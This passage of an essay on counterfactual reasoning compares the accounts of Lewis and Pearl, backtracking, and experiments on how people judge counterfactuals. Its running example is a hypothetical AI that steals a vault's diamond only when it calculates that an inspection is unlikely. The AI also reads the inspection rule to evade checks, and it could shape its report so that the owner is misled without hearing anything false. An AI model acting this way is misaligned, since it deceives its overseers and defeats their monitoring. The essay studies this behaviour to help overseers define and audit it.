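Using only the statistics, Balke and Pearl compute bounds, which for this party are about 89 and 100 per cent. Bounds for a vault could be much wider. Even with years of records of what an AI did with and without visitors, we may not know what it would have done on a particular day unless we know how it decides.

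### Surgery instead of miracles

Pearl objects that Lewis's account rests on an abstract notion of similarity between worlds, when the mechanisms that operate in those worlds are enough. He replaces Lewis's "elusive" miracles with "mini-surgeries" on equations. We can derive a ranking of worlds from the equations, but we don't need it to get an answer. He also thinks his account is closer to how people reason. They agree quickly about counterfactuals even when they know little about the case, so whatever measure of similarity they share must come from something compact.

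The case of Nixon's button is simple on Pearl's account. We replace the equation for the button, leave the equations for the wire and the missiles as they were, and the war follows. We would have to alter a second equation to stop the signal, and pressing the button doesn't require that. We don't need to consider traces of the press, such as fingerprints or the light leaving the window.

Lewis took the harder approach of using miracles because he hoped to reduce causation to something else. Glynn explains in *Of Miracles and Interventions* that an intervention, unlike a miracle, is a causal notion. The philosopher James Woodward uses interventions to analyse causation, so he cannot achieve the reduction Lewis wanted.

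Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, brings the two accounts closer together by describing an intervention as a precise version of Lewis's "little miracle". He also compares it with imaging, Lewis's procedure for revising probabilities. In imaging, the probability of each world that the supposition excludes moves to the worlds most similar to it. The result is the same as an intervention's if worlds with the same history up to the action count as equally similar, and if equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to what they already had.

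We can try this on the vault, counting the schedule as its history. Unaudited days without a visitor have a probability of 0.882. Imaging moves all of it to unaudited days with a visitor, which had 0.018, so the chance of an empty pedestal becomes 0.9. If we had instead learned that someone visited, we would have divided the 0.882 among all days with a visitor in proportion to their original probabilities. Most of it would have gone to audit days, and the chance of an empty pedestal would have been about 0.15.

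### Do the two accounts follow the same logic?

Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), compared the accounts by the rules of inference that hold in each. Two rules hold in both. Effectiveness means that if we force I to 1, then I is 1. Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through a chain of others, they found these two rules sufficient, and concluded that Pearl's account adds no restrictions to Lewis's there. A third rule, reversibility, holds in causal models with feedback but not in Lewis's account. (All three still appear as properties of every structural causal model in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).)

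The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thinks their argument does not support their conclusion. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that reversibility also holds in models without feedback, so those models do obey a rule that Lewis's rankings can break. Consider two statements about a day with no visit and a theft:

- If there had been a visit, the AI would have left the diamond alone.
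- If the AI had left the diamond alone, there would have been a visit.

Someone who reasons back to the schedule will want to accept both conditionals. Lewis's general framework allows this if days with a visit and an honest AI rank as closer than days with only one. Reversibility rules it out, because if a visit and honesty would each bring about the other, both must already be the case. In a model without feedback, one of them comes first in the causal order, and forcing the later one doesn't change the earlier one.

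Halpern then proves that every causal model without feedback corresponds to a similarity ranking on which the same counterfactuals are true, and that every ranking of a certain restricted kind corresponds to such a model. To build the ranking, we keep the background conditions, solve the altered equations, and count the result as the closest world. For the vault, the closest world with an inspection has R = 0, N = 0, I = 1, A = 1, D = 0 and S = 0. It breaks exactly one of the vault's laws, the equation for I. So in a vault without feedback, a follower of Lewis can accept all of Pearl's answers by adopting the right ranking, which need not be the one that Lewis's own four criteria produce.

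With feedback, the match can fail in the other direction. Halpern constructs a model with three variables, all 0, whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. If the first variable were 1, the second would be 1 and the third 0. If the second were 1, the third would be 1 and the first 0. If the third were 1, the first would be 1 and the second 0. No ranking of worlds can make all three counterfactuals true. Take a closest world in which at least one variable is 1, and suppose the first variable is 1 there. The second must then be 1 too. This is therefore also a closest world in which the second is 1, so the third must be 1. But the third must be 0 if the first is 1. Starting from the second or third variable gives the same contradiction.

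This argument also shows the gap in the 1998 paper. Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms because it has "or" in the antecedent, which causal models do not allow. But "at least one variable is 1" contains an "or", and the proof depends on that statement even though the conclusion can be stated without it. Halpern doubts that models like his three-variable one describe anything real, and he suspects that adding time can often remove feedback. The vault case has no feedback, since the AI acts at ten and the visitor arrives at noon.

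The ban on "or" matters more for an owner who asks what a human would have seen if she had come for an audit or on impulse. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that many closeness rankings fit the same causal model, because the model determines closeness only for antecedents that set variables. Someone has to specify how the choice between audit and impulse would have been made.

### A guard without a journey

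The two accounts give different answers about the guard who lives three hours away. Lewis's criteria wrongly imply that she would find the diamond if the AI spotted her on the road. We can model this case by adding a variable G for her setting off, which causes both the visit and the AI's spotting her. When we force I to 1, G stays at 0, so the AI expects nobody and takes the diamond. The visitor then finds an empty pedestal however far away she lives.

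If we change only the inspection, the inspector is in the vault even though no car has come up the road and nobody has opened the outer door. This is harmless in the seven-variable model, because S = D whenever I = 1. But suppose the vault's lights come on only when the outer door opens, and the inspector needs light to see. Opening the door is a cause of the inspection, so do(I=1) leaves the door shut. The vault stays dark, and she sees no diamond even on days when it is there. The owner can also force the door open, but if the AI has a sensor on the door, that second intervention alerts it.

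The visitor also has no reason for coming. An auditor might examine the stone with a magnifying glass, and a curious guard would glance at it from the doorway, but with R and N both at 0, the visitor is neither. If fakes were possible, the owner would have to specify how closely this visitor looks, because the equations for auditors and guards would not cover her.

### Can one equation change alone?

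Pearl's method assumes that we can replace one equation without changing the others. This assumption is called modularity, and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems generally satisfy it. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) uses a toaster as one of its examples. Heat expands a sensor until it completes a circuit, a magnet pulls back a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. The lever clearly causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing can move one without the other while the toaster is intact.

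Here she argues against one version of modularity, on which every effect has a cause of its own that can set it to any value. If causation required this, she says, either nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused, or the events inside such a bomb would not cause one another. Daniel Hausman and Woodward had defended a link between causation and this kind of separate control. They restate their argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004), acknowledging that her comments exposed gaps in it but not accepting all her criticisms.

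Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that surgery is an operation on symbols and implies nothing about what anyone can physically do. No legislation can stop people smoking without also affecting other things, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and often estimate it indirectly. He also argues that replacing an equation doesn't require changing the law behind it. Two falling objects both accelerate at g. If we catch one, its acceleration is 0 because our hand adds a force that cancels gravity. Gravity itself hasn't changed, and the other object still accelerates at g.

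That answers the objection that do(I=1) is meaningless if nobody could carry it out. The owner only wants to define a question. But the bolted rack problem can also arise in a vault. Suppose the pulse that unlocks the door also writes an entry in the AI's log, and the AI can return the diamond within seconds of reading it. If the model's author makes the pulse the cause of the log entry, forcing a visit leaves the log blank and the pedestal empty. If she makes the visit itself the cause, the AI reads the entry and returns the diamond, so the visitor sees it. As long as pulse and visit always occur together, she can't tell from past records which arrow is right and has to look at the wiring.

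### An AI that reads the inspection rule

A different failure occurs when the AI responds to the way inspections come about. Balke and Pearl analyse drug trials in which some patients don't take the treatment assigned to them. They assume that a patient with given characteristics has the same chance of responding to the drug whether she chose it or a policy imposed it. This is usually reasonable for a pill, which works the same way whoever decided she should take it. The assumption can fail for an AI that studies its inspectors, because the AI may respond differently to an imposed inspection than to one that came about in the usual way.

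Suppose the AI reads the company's rule for sending people in, works out the chance of a visit that day, and steals only if the chance is below 5 per cent. It steals on days with no audit scheduled, when the chance is 2 per cent, but not on audit days, when a visit is certain. Its behavior fits A = 1 − R on every day in the records. To find out what visitors would see, the company then starts sending someone in at random one day in ten. This raises the chance of a visit on days with no audit scheduled to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8 per cent, so the AI stops stealing.

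Every random visitor then reports a diamond, whereas do(I=1) in the original model gave a diamond only 10 per cent of the time. The visitors are right about the days they visited, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the diamond was also there before the random visits began. Changing the equation for I also changed the AI's behavior, because the AI acted partly on the inspection rule.

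Cartwright raised this kind of problem in the 2007 book to which Pearl was replying. She wrote that we can usually be sure a real policy will not bring about a change by "a precise incision", and so real policies can break the rule of composition. Suppose an audit is scheduled but the auditor falls ill at eleven. Nobody inspects, and the diamond is safe. By composition, forcing "no inspection" on that day should change nothing. But if the company had prevented the inspection by cancelling all audits the week before, the AI would have known and taken the diamond.

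We can fix this by making the rule a variable, F. Let I depend on F, R and N, and A on F and R. Then do(I=1) keeps the ordinary rule in force, and on the actual day the visitor finds an empty pedestal, which is correct. If we instead set F to "inspect every day", the AI reads the new rule and the visitor finds the diamond. Pearl gives Cartwright a similar answer, that we can analyse a messy real policy by breaking it down into single interventions. That works for the vault if the author knows that the AI reads the rule. She could not have learned this from the old records, because the rule had never changed.

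### Who chose the variables?

So far the answer has changed whenever the model's author added a variable or moved an arrow, so a critic could say that the counterfactual has no answer independent of the model. Suppose an author carelessly leaves out the schedule, and her records come from a period when every inspection was a scheduled audit. The AI stole on exactly the days without an inspection, so her equation A = 1 − I fits the records perfectly. When she forces I to 1 in her model, the AI leaves the diamond alone and the visitor sees it. A colleague who has the same records but includes the schedule concludes that the visitor would see an empty pedestal.

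In one of Pearl's examples, omitting a variable changes the answer even though no arrow is wrong. A diner who had a terrible meal at the first of three restaurants wishes she had told her taxi driver to take her to either of the other two. Drivers in the town take 80 per cent of customers to the first restaurant and 10 per cent to each of the others, so the other two seem equally likely if the first is excluded. But suppose a tenth of the drivers always go to the third, while the rest go to the first eight times in nine and to the second otherwise. With the first excluded, the rest all go to the second, so the diner has a 90 per cent chance of ending up there. Pearl takes this as a warning against giving "or" antecedents an automatic meaning.

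The reply to the critic is that an author may choose her variables but not what is true of them. The equation A = 1 − I implies that sending someone in at noon would have stopped a theft at ten. That is implausible because the theft came first, and a single guard looking in on impulse would be enough to refute it.

An author can also safely leave out some variables. If she drops D and writes S = 1 − A for days with a visitor, nothing changes. If she drops the schedule, I and A have an unlisted common cause. Balke and Pearl handle such cases by letting the two variables' background conditions depend on each other and specifying their joint probabilities, with no arrow between the variables. Forcing I then leaves A as it was, and the pedestal is empty again. Two models with different variables will give the same result for a given intervention on the variables they share, if both describe the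 same vault correctly.

The owner may have no way to check that condition. Pearl describes a structural model as a representation of someone's beliefs about how things work, and here the beliefs belong to a person who doesn't know how to operate the actuators. If the visitor can affect the diamond through a channel the owner has never heard of, the owner can carry out all three steps correctly and still get the wrong answer.

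## What does the clause mean if the past may differ, and do people read it that way?

Someone who says "if a human had inspected the vault, there would have to have been an audit" keeps everything she knows about how the vault works but supposes that events before the visit were different. Lewis accepted such backtracking only in special contexts, and Pearl's surgery excludes it. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) propose what they believe is the first complete set of general rules for backtracking within causal models.

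### The firing squad

An example of Pearl's illustrates the difference between backtracking and intervention. A court orders an execution, a captain signals to riflemen A and B, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The captain signals only if the court gives the order, each rifleman shoots only if the captain signals, and one bullet is enough to kill. What would have happened if rifleman A had not shot?

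On the intervention reading, we replace only the equation for rifleman A so that he doesn't shoot, perhaps because he disobeyed or his rifle jammed. The court still gives the order and rifleman B still shoots, so the prisoner is dead. If we backtrack, rifleman A still obeys his captain, so he must have held his fire because the captain didn't signal, and the captain must not have signaled because the court gave no order. Then rifleman B doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

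Von Kügelgen and colleagues think that the two readings suit different tasks and that neither answer is the correct one. A historian would have to judge whether a disobedient rifleman or a lenient court is the smaller change to history.

The court's order is the only background condition in this example, so the day could have gone only one other way. The vault example has two such conditions, the audit schedule and the guard's impulse, and either can lead someone to visit.

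### Which past?

Let u stand for the actual background conditions and u* for the supposed ones. The account adds a "backtracking conditional", P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each supposed background for a given actual one, before we look at any evidence. Multiplying it by the prior probability of u gives a probability for every pair:

P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* | u)

The calculation has three steps, loosely modelled on Pearl's:

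1. Cross-world abduction: keep only the pairs in which u fits what happened and u* makes the antecedent true, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Marginalisation: sum over u, which leaves probabilities for u* alone.
3. Prediction: solve the unchanged equations for each u*.

On the vault's actual day, R and N are both 0. Three other backgrounds would bring about an inspection:

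| R* | N* | Why she is there | What she sees | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | impulse | an empty pedestal | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | audit | the diamond | 0.098 |
| 1 | 1 | both | the diamond | 0.002 |

The equations determine what she sees in each row, but the weight of each row depends on P_B. Von Kügelgen and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of P_B open.

One option, which they call extreme, is to ignore the actual day and draw the background afresh from its prior. The chance that she sees a diamond is then 0.100/0.118, or about 85 per cent, the same as if the owner had merely learned that somebody inspected. The visit has become evidence about what the AI did two hours earlier. (Decision theorists argue over similar evidence in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of someone's choice.)

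Another option is to weight each background by exp(−d), where d is its distance from the actual background u, so that closer backgrounds count more. If d is the number of changed conditions, the chance of a diamond is about 58 per cent. If only the smallest changes count, the audit and the impulse tie, and the chance is 50 per cent. On the philosopher Eric Hiddleston's 2005 account, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in every minimally different model that obeys the causal laws. This tie therefore leaves the owner without an answer, as ties between worlds do on Lewis's account.

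We can also combine the two options:

P_B(u* | u) = P(u*)^α × exp(−β d(u*, u)) / Z

Here α controls how much the prior counts, β controls how much distance counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are the results for the vault, where the diamond is actually gone:

| Weighting | Chance that she sees a diamond |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (fresh draw from the prior) | 0.85 |
| α = 0.5, β very large | 0.70 |
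| α = 0, β = 1 | 0.58 |
| α = 0, β very large (the two single changes tie) | 0.50 |

If the prior counts fully (α = 1), distance hardly matters. The chance stays at 84 or 85 per cent whatever β is, because audits are about five times as common as impulsive visits. The owner cannot work out which α to use from the facts about the vault.

The psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp use a different weighting in their model of human judgement. In its later form, each background condition keeps its actual value with probability s, for "stability", and otherwise takes a fresh value from its prior. Even a high s doesn't protect the actual schedule in the vault, because supposing that she did inspect rules out the case in which nothing changes, and the odds between audit and impulse stay at about five to one. The chance of a diamond falls only from 85 to 83 per cent as s rises towards 1.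 At exactly 1, nothing can change, so no inspection is possible.

### Do the formal requirements narrow the choice?

The paper lists three properties that a backtracking conditional might reasonably have. The most likely supposed background should be the actual one. The step from u to u* should be as probable as the reverse. Each condition's supposed value should depend only on its own actual value. Counting changed conditions satisfies all three, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures in the table.

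But a symmetric rule can change the probability of an audit, which the paper overlooks. The paper's proof that symmetry is equivalent to giving the supposed background the same prior as the actual one fails for the vault's schedule. Suppose R flips with probability 0.2, whatever its actual value. This rule is symmetric, yet it raises the probability of an audit from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. A symmetric rule treats a change to something rare like a change to something common, so it can't also keep audits as rare as they actually are. The owner has to decide whether she cares more about symmetry or about preserving the audit rate.

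She may also think that some conditions change more readily than others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the effect with three quantities, where Y is X plus some noise and Z is X plus Y plus some noise. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and we ask what Z would have been had Y been 3. If we attribute the whole change to Y's own noise, Z is 3, as it would be under an intervention. If we attribute it all to X, Z is 4, because X also affects Z directly. With a bell-shaped closeness measure, the most likely value is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r measures how readily X changes compared with Y's noise, so the answer can lie anywhere between 3 and 4.

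In the vault example, the guard's impulse N corresponds to Y's own noise because it affects only the inspection, and the schedule R corresponds to X because the AI reads it. If N changes far more readily than R, the visitor finds an empty pedestal, as she does under do(I=1). Backtracking misleads the owner only when it changes a cause of the visit that also influences the AI.

### Choosing what may change

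This suggests that she should rule out changes to the schedule altogether. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) develop this idea in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They worry that unrestricted backtracking may revise conditions unrelated to the question, so they let the modeller choose a "scope", the set of background conditions that may differ. All others keep their actual values. A scope can therefore forbid a change that a distance measure would only discourage.

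For the vault, the scope settles almost everything:

| What may differ | What the visitor sees |
|---|---|
| nothing | no inspection is possible |
| only the guard's impulse | an empty pedestal |
| only the schedule | the diamond |
| both | either, depending on the weights |

Widening the scope can't make a possible antecedent impossible, as long as every change allowed before is still allowed. But it can change the answer, as it does here, where only the second row gives the right one. *Causality Without Causal Models* makes the same point for rankings of worlds, where fixing more variables gradually turns a reading that allows backtracking into one that forbids it.

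One could backtrack only when necessary instead of fixing the scope in advance. Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues do this in their 2024 work on "natural counterfactuals", changing the causes of the antecedent only as far as they must to keep the supposed case realistic. For the vault, we can treat "realistic" as a minimum probability. On a day without an audit, the chance of an inspection is 2 per cent. If the minimum is 1 per cent, the visit can happen without changing the schedule, and the visitor finds an empty pedestal. If the minimum is 5 per cent, the schedule has to change, and she finds the diamond. So the rarer unscheduled visits are, the more easily this rule gives the wrong answer, even though their rarity is what lets the AI steal safely.

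The philosopher Tyrus Fisher has the opposite idea of necessity. He backtracks whenever some background would lawfully produce the antecedent, and intervenes only when none would. For example, if the company welds the vault shut, the equation for the inspection becomes I = 0, and no schedule or impulse can bring anyone in. The counterfactual then has an answer under do(I=1) but not under pure backtracking.

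To cover both cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined framework in which each variable has a switch that either lets it follow its ordinary equation or forces a particular value on it. The switches count as background conditions, so the modeller can state how likely a broken law is compared with a different past. In the original vault, this adds a third way for the visitor to get in. If audit, impulse and force are equally likely, and only single changes are considered, the chance of a diamond falls from one half to one third, because a forced visit does not change the schedule.

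*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) is more general, using probability spaces that cover the actual and the supposed world together. For every backtracking model, one of these spaces carries the same counterfactual information. This gives the owner more ways to state her choice, but she still has to make it.

### Why engineers want backtracking

Most of the recent technical work aims to explain decisions made by machine-learning systems, which is a different purpose from the owner's. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may ask what would have had to be different about her for the model to approve it. An answer that keeps the causal laws describes an applicant who could exist, with savings that fit her income, while an answer that changes only one number may describe someone who couldn't.

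Kladny and colleagues adapted backtracking to neural networks in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023). Their method returns the single most likely alternative instead of a spread of probabilities. This suits explanations, since people want to hear one story, but for the vault it would be worse than the figures above. With a fresh draw from the prior, the most likely alternative is an audit, so the answer would be "a diamond" instead of an 85 per cent chance of one. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also explains a model's output by keeping the equations and adjusting the hidden inputs.

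The evidence also may not reveal the actual background. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) starts from every background that fits the evidence and moves each one to the nearest background that makes the antecedent true, measuring nearness by squared distance. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently.

We can try this on the vault where auditors cancel one audit in five. Let a third background condition record whether they are in a cancelling mood that day, and suppose the owner knows only that nobody came. Three cases remain:

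- No audit was on the schedule and the auditors were not in a cancelling mood (78 per cent). Adding an audit or an impulse is then one change, so the two tie.
- No audit was on the schedule and the auditors were in a cancelling mood (20 per cent). An audit would now need two changes, so the nearest visit is an impulse and the pedestal is empty.
- The auditors cancelled an audit (2 per cent). The AI had already left the diamond alone, so any visitor sees it.

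The chance of a diamond can be anywhere from 2 to 80 per cent, depending on how we break the tie, and every choice in that range is optimal. The upper limit depends partly on a mood that affected nothing on a day without an audit.

Liu and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which the supposed background conditions must stay independent of each other. In the original vault, this rules out a mixture of audit days and impulse days, because R and N can be independent and never both 0 only if one of them is certain to be 1. The least change is therefore either a certain audit or a certain impulse, and a tie between two definite answers replaces the 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues present least change as a modelling choice, not as something that follows from keeping the laws, and the vault example supports this view.

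Backtracking needs less information than intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models that give the same outcomes for every background also give the same backtracking answers, even if their causal arrows differ. In the vault example, an unlocking pulse and a visit always occur together, and the owner couldn't tell which of them wrote the entry in the AI's log. If she backtracks, she no longer has to look at the wiring. Every ordinary visit comes with a log entry, and the AI reads it and returns the diamond, so the answer is "a diamond" whichever one wrote the entry. But that answer doesn't tell her where the diamond was while nobody was there.

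### What people say about simple devices

If the formal accounts leave the choice open, the people who ask such questions may have already made it. Psychologists have tested this with the structure of the firing squad, often using plain components in place of soldiers. Component A makes B and C operate, and they make D operate. In a "disjunctive" device, either B or C is enough for D, and in a "conjunctive" device, D needs both.

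Steven Sloman and David Lagnado ran an early version of this experiment in 2005. They told participants that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. They then asked whether D, and whether A, would have occurred if B had not. For D, 80 per cent said yes, and for A, 79 per cent did. With concrete stories instead of letters, the figures were 78 and 81 per cent. Pearl's account predicts these answers, since removing B does not change A, and C still causes D.

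Lance Rips's 2010 experiments suggested the opposite. His participants' judgements about causes depended on how common those causes were, how they combined and how reliably they worked. None of these should matter if people cut the antecedent off from its causes. In later work with Brian Edwards, participants considered a device in which either A or D alone would reliably make B operate. Almost all of them said that if B had not operated, neither A nor D would have.

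Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado suspected in *Back on track* (2013) that the order of the questions explained the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect D before the cause A. Rips and Edwards had let people choose the order, and most worked from left to right, starting with A.

They first repeated the later experiment online with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight devices. The average answers closely matched the originals, with a correlation of 0.92. For the reliable conjunctive device, 24 people backtracked and 8 answered as Pearl's account predicts.

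They then recruited 320 people, gave each of them a single device and controlled the order. Half answered about A, then C, then D, and half went in reverse. Each answer locked before the next question appeared. The counts below cover all three answers, and the last column follows by subtraction:

| Order | Fits backtracking | Fits intervention | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause first (A, C, D) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
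| effect first (D, C, A) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Starting with the effect more than halved the number of people who backtracked. The order also changed their answers about D. On a scale from −1 (would not have operated) to 1 (would have operated), the average for a working disjunctive device was 0.5 when D came first and 0 when it came last.

About half the participants, shown in the last column, gave a set of answers that fits neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people reason about one part of the device at a time. Someone who starts with D may say that it would still have operated, so she must say that C did too. When she reaches A, she finds that B was off and C was on, although A controls both. She can suppose that B was faulty or that C started by itself, but she had neither in mind when she began.

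### Do people always backtrack?

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, have since fitted four models to the answers of the same 320 people. The models either backtrack or intervene, and either carry earlier answers forward or start afresh with each question. A lower score means a better fit, and random guessing scores 665:

| | Starts afresh | Carries answers forward |
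|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 613 | 575 |
| Backtracking | 573 | 502 |

Adding memory to the intervention model improves it about as much as adding backtracking does, and the best model has both. In that model, people keep each earlier answer in mind about two-thirds of the time.

Navarre and colleagues conclude from their best model that people always backtrack, but often stop at a nearby cause that nobody mentioned. On this account, a participant who says that the officer would still have given the order has supposed that the soldier ignored it. Her answers look like those of someone reasoning by intervention, because she traces the change to a hidden cause and no further. In the vault case, likewise, changing the guard's impulse gives the same result as do(I=1).

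The fit is good evidence that people build on their earlier answers, but weaker evidence that everyone backtracks. The main comparison of four models leaves out an obvious rival, in which some people intervene and others backtrack, and the data come from the experiment that prompted the theory. The dispute matters less to the owner than it seems, because she needs to know where people stop, whatever we call the way they got there.

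### What sets it off

Wording affects how often people backtrack. Rips and Edwards found less backtracking when they asked people to suppose that a component had "failed" than when it had "not operated". "Failed" suggests a fault inside the component, so people don't need to look further back for a cause. Unreliable links also reduced backtracking, presumably because a component that only usually works can stop without a change in its causes. Arregui (2005) observes in *layering modalities* that people usually judge backtracking counterfactuals false, but that a supportive context and the phrase "would have to have" can make them acceptable.

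People also backtrack when the antecedent seems to need an explanation. *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, 2012) gives the example of Bill, who isn't carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If we change only whether he has an umbrella, the day stays dry. But many listeners will wonder why he has it, and rain is a good reason. The paper's experiments support the view that this need for an explanation and a reluctance to give up certain facts both affect how people interpret counterfactuals. Participants changed a cause even where it didn't guarantee its effect, which Hiddleston's theory doesn't predict.

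They use the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's measure of explanation, which is how much a proposed cause raises the probability of what it is meant to explain. An inspection of the vault has a prior probability of 0.118, so it is surprising enough to prompt the question "why?". An audit and an impulse each raise that probability to 1, so the two explanations tie on this measure, as they did in the closeness calculation. If the listener breaks the tie by asking which is more common, she will choose the audit and expect the visitor to find a diamond.

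### Do language models choose a reading?

An AI that answers the owner's questions also has to interpret them, and existing tests provide little evidence of how it would do so. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) compares a language model's answers to factual questions with its answers to counterfactual ones, in one case using every integer from 1 to 400. It computes two probabilities from GPT-4's answers. The "probability of necessity", the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, is 0.984. The "probability of sufficiency", the chance that the cause would have produced the effect where both were absent, is 0.505.

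These numbers measure reasoning under a reading the researchers have already chosen, since each query sets a variable to a new value. They don't show whether a model would otherwise keep the variable's causes fixed or infer that they had differed too. To test this directly, researchers could reuse the 2013 design by describing the device, asking about B's absence in both orders, and counting the backtracking answers. No such test of language models seems to have been published. A model trained on human writing could well have picked up the order effect.

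### Can the owner rely on ordinary usage?

The inspection standard would be simpler if the owner could rely on the ordinary meaning of her question. The experiments provide some support for this. "What would a human have seen?" is about an effect and doesn't mention the schedule, and when people started with the effect, answers that fit intervention outnumbered backtracking ones by 68 to 15. On the intervention reading, the visitor finds an empty pedestal, which is correct.

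But the same people might answer differently if the conversation began differently. Suppose the AI's report opens with a paragraph on why anyone would enter the vault, and the owner agrees that it would probably have been for an audit. If she carries that answer forward, as most participants seem to have done, she has accepted that the diamond would be there before she asks about it, and the AI has told her nothing false. Usage is therefore a poor guide to what the clause means when the system under examination can influence the wording and order of the questions.

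Training a reporter on human answers would leave the problem in place, because the reporter would copy the mixture of readings in the data, and that mixture depends on who wrote the questionnaire. A majority vote might help for some orders, but with the cause first, neither reading came close to a majority.

These devices differ greatly from a vault. The participants had nothing to lose, and component A's behavior did not depend on whether someone might look. An owner who knows that the AI reads the schedule may be much more careful about imagining a different schedule. No participant in these studies had to judge a case involving a deceiver, so the size of the effect in such cases is unknown.

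The owner can avoid much of the ambiguity by naming the cause of the visit. If she asks "What would a guard have seen had she looked in on impulse?", the answer is an empty pedestal on the nearest-world reading, the intervention reading and any backtracking reading that leaves the schedule alone. Even if we redraw the schedule from its prior, the chance of a diamond is only 10 per cent, down from 85. The question works because the AI in this vault can't foresee an impulse, and the owner has to know that before asking.

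## Should the AI's own actions be held fixed?

An owner who asks what a guard would have seen on an impulsive visit has specified why the visit happens, but not what the AI does in that imagined case. On the actual day, the AI stole the diamond at ten. When the owner imagines a visit at noon, she can hold that theft fixed, work out afresh what the AI would have done, or suppose that the AI did nothing.

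### Four treatments of the AI

We can give the options names:

- Acts held fixed: every action of the AI, before and after the inspection, stays as it actually was.
- Free to react: the AI's policy stays as it was, and its later actions respond to the inspection.
- Forewarned: the AI chooses its actions knowing that the inspection will happen.
- Inactive: the AI does nothing, whatever it actually did.

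To forewarn the AI we need one more variable, K, which is 1 if the AI expects an inspection. In the basic vault the audit schedule is its only source of information, so K = R, and its policy A = 1 − R is the same as A = 1 − K. Forewarning sets K to 1 and leaves R at 0, so the AI knows about the visit even though the visit isn't an audit. All four treatments also set I to 1. These are the results for the actual day, when the diamond is gone:

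| Treatment | What determines A | A | D | What the visitor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts held fixed | its actual value | 1 | 0 | an empty pedestal |
| Free to react | A = 1 − K, with K = 0 | 1 | 0 | an empty pedestal |
| Forewarned | A = 1 − K, with K = 1 | 0 | 1 | the diamond |
| Inactive | we set it to 0 | 0 | 1 | the diamond |

Holding the AI's actions fixed gives the same result here as leaving it free to react, because this AI can do nothing once the visitor is at the door. Both approaches give the right answer on all four kinds of day in the model. If the AI is instead assumed to be forewarned or inactive, the visitor sees a diamond on all four kinds of day. That answer is no more informative than the camera, and it is right only on the one day in ten when the diamond is there.

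### Where the policy comes from

The equation A = 1 − R describes what the AI does but not why. One explanation is that this AI, like the one that read the company's inspection rule, steals only if the chance of an inspection is below 5 per cent. This threshold follows if an undetected theft is worth 1 to the AI, a theft that an inspector discovers is worth −19, and leaving the diamond alone is worth 0. If the chance of an inspection is p, theft is worth (1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p on average, which is positive only when p is below 0.05. A = 1 − R is the AI's best policy under the company's present rule, but it might not be under a different rule.

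*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents this kind of dependence by adding nodes to the causal diagram. Each ordinary variable gets a "mechanism" node, which stands for the rule that sets it. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. In the vault example, an arrow runs from the rule for inspections to the AI's policy.

Their example is a mouse on ice with a square to its left and another to its right. The mouse chooses a direction, and it moves that way 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the cheese is instead on the right only 10 per cent of the time, a mouse that doesn't know this still chooses right, and its chance falls to 30 per cent. A mouse that does know chooses left and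 still has a 70 per cent chance.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws a general distinction between two kinds of intervention, which the two mice illustrate. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and they keep those policies even if they would now regret them. A pre-policy intervention comes before, so the agents know about it and choose accordingly. In the vault, leaving the AI free to react makes do(I=1) a post-policy intervention on the visit. The policy A = 1 − R stays in place, and on the actual day the AI steals and loses 19. Forewarning the AI makes the intervention pre-policy. The AI then knows before choosing that someone will inspect whatever the schedule, so theft is worth −19 and it leaves the diamond alone.

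Hammond and colleagues point out that "before" and "after" describe what the AI knows when it chooses, not the order of events. A noon visit can be pre-policy if the AI learned of it at eight. The AI can still respond to a post-policy intervention if its policy already includes a rule for what to do when the door opens.

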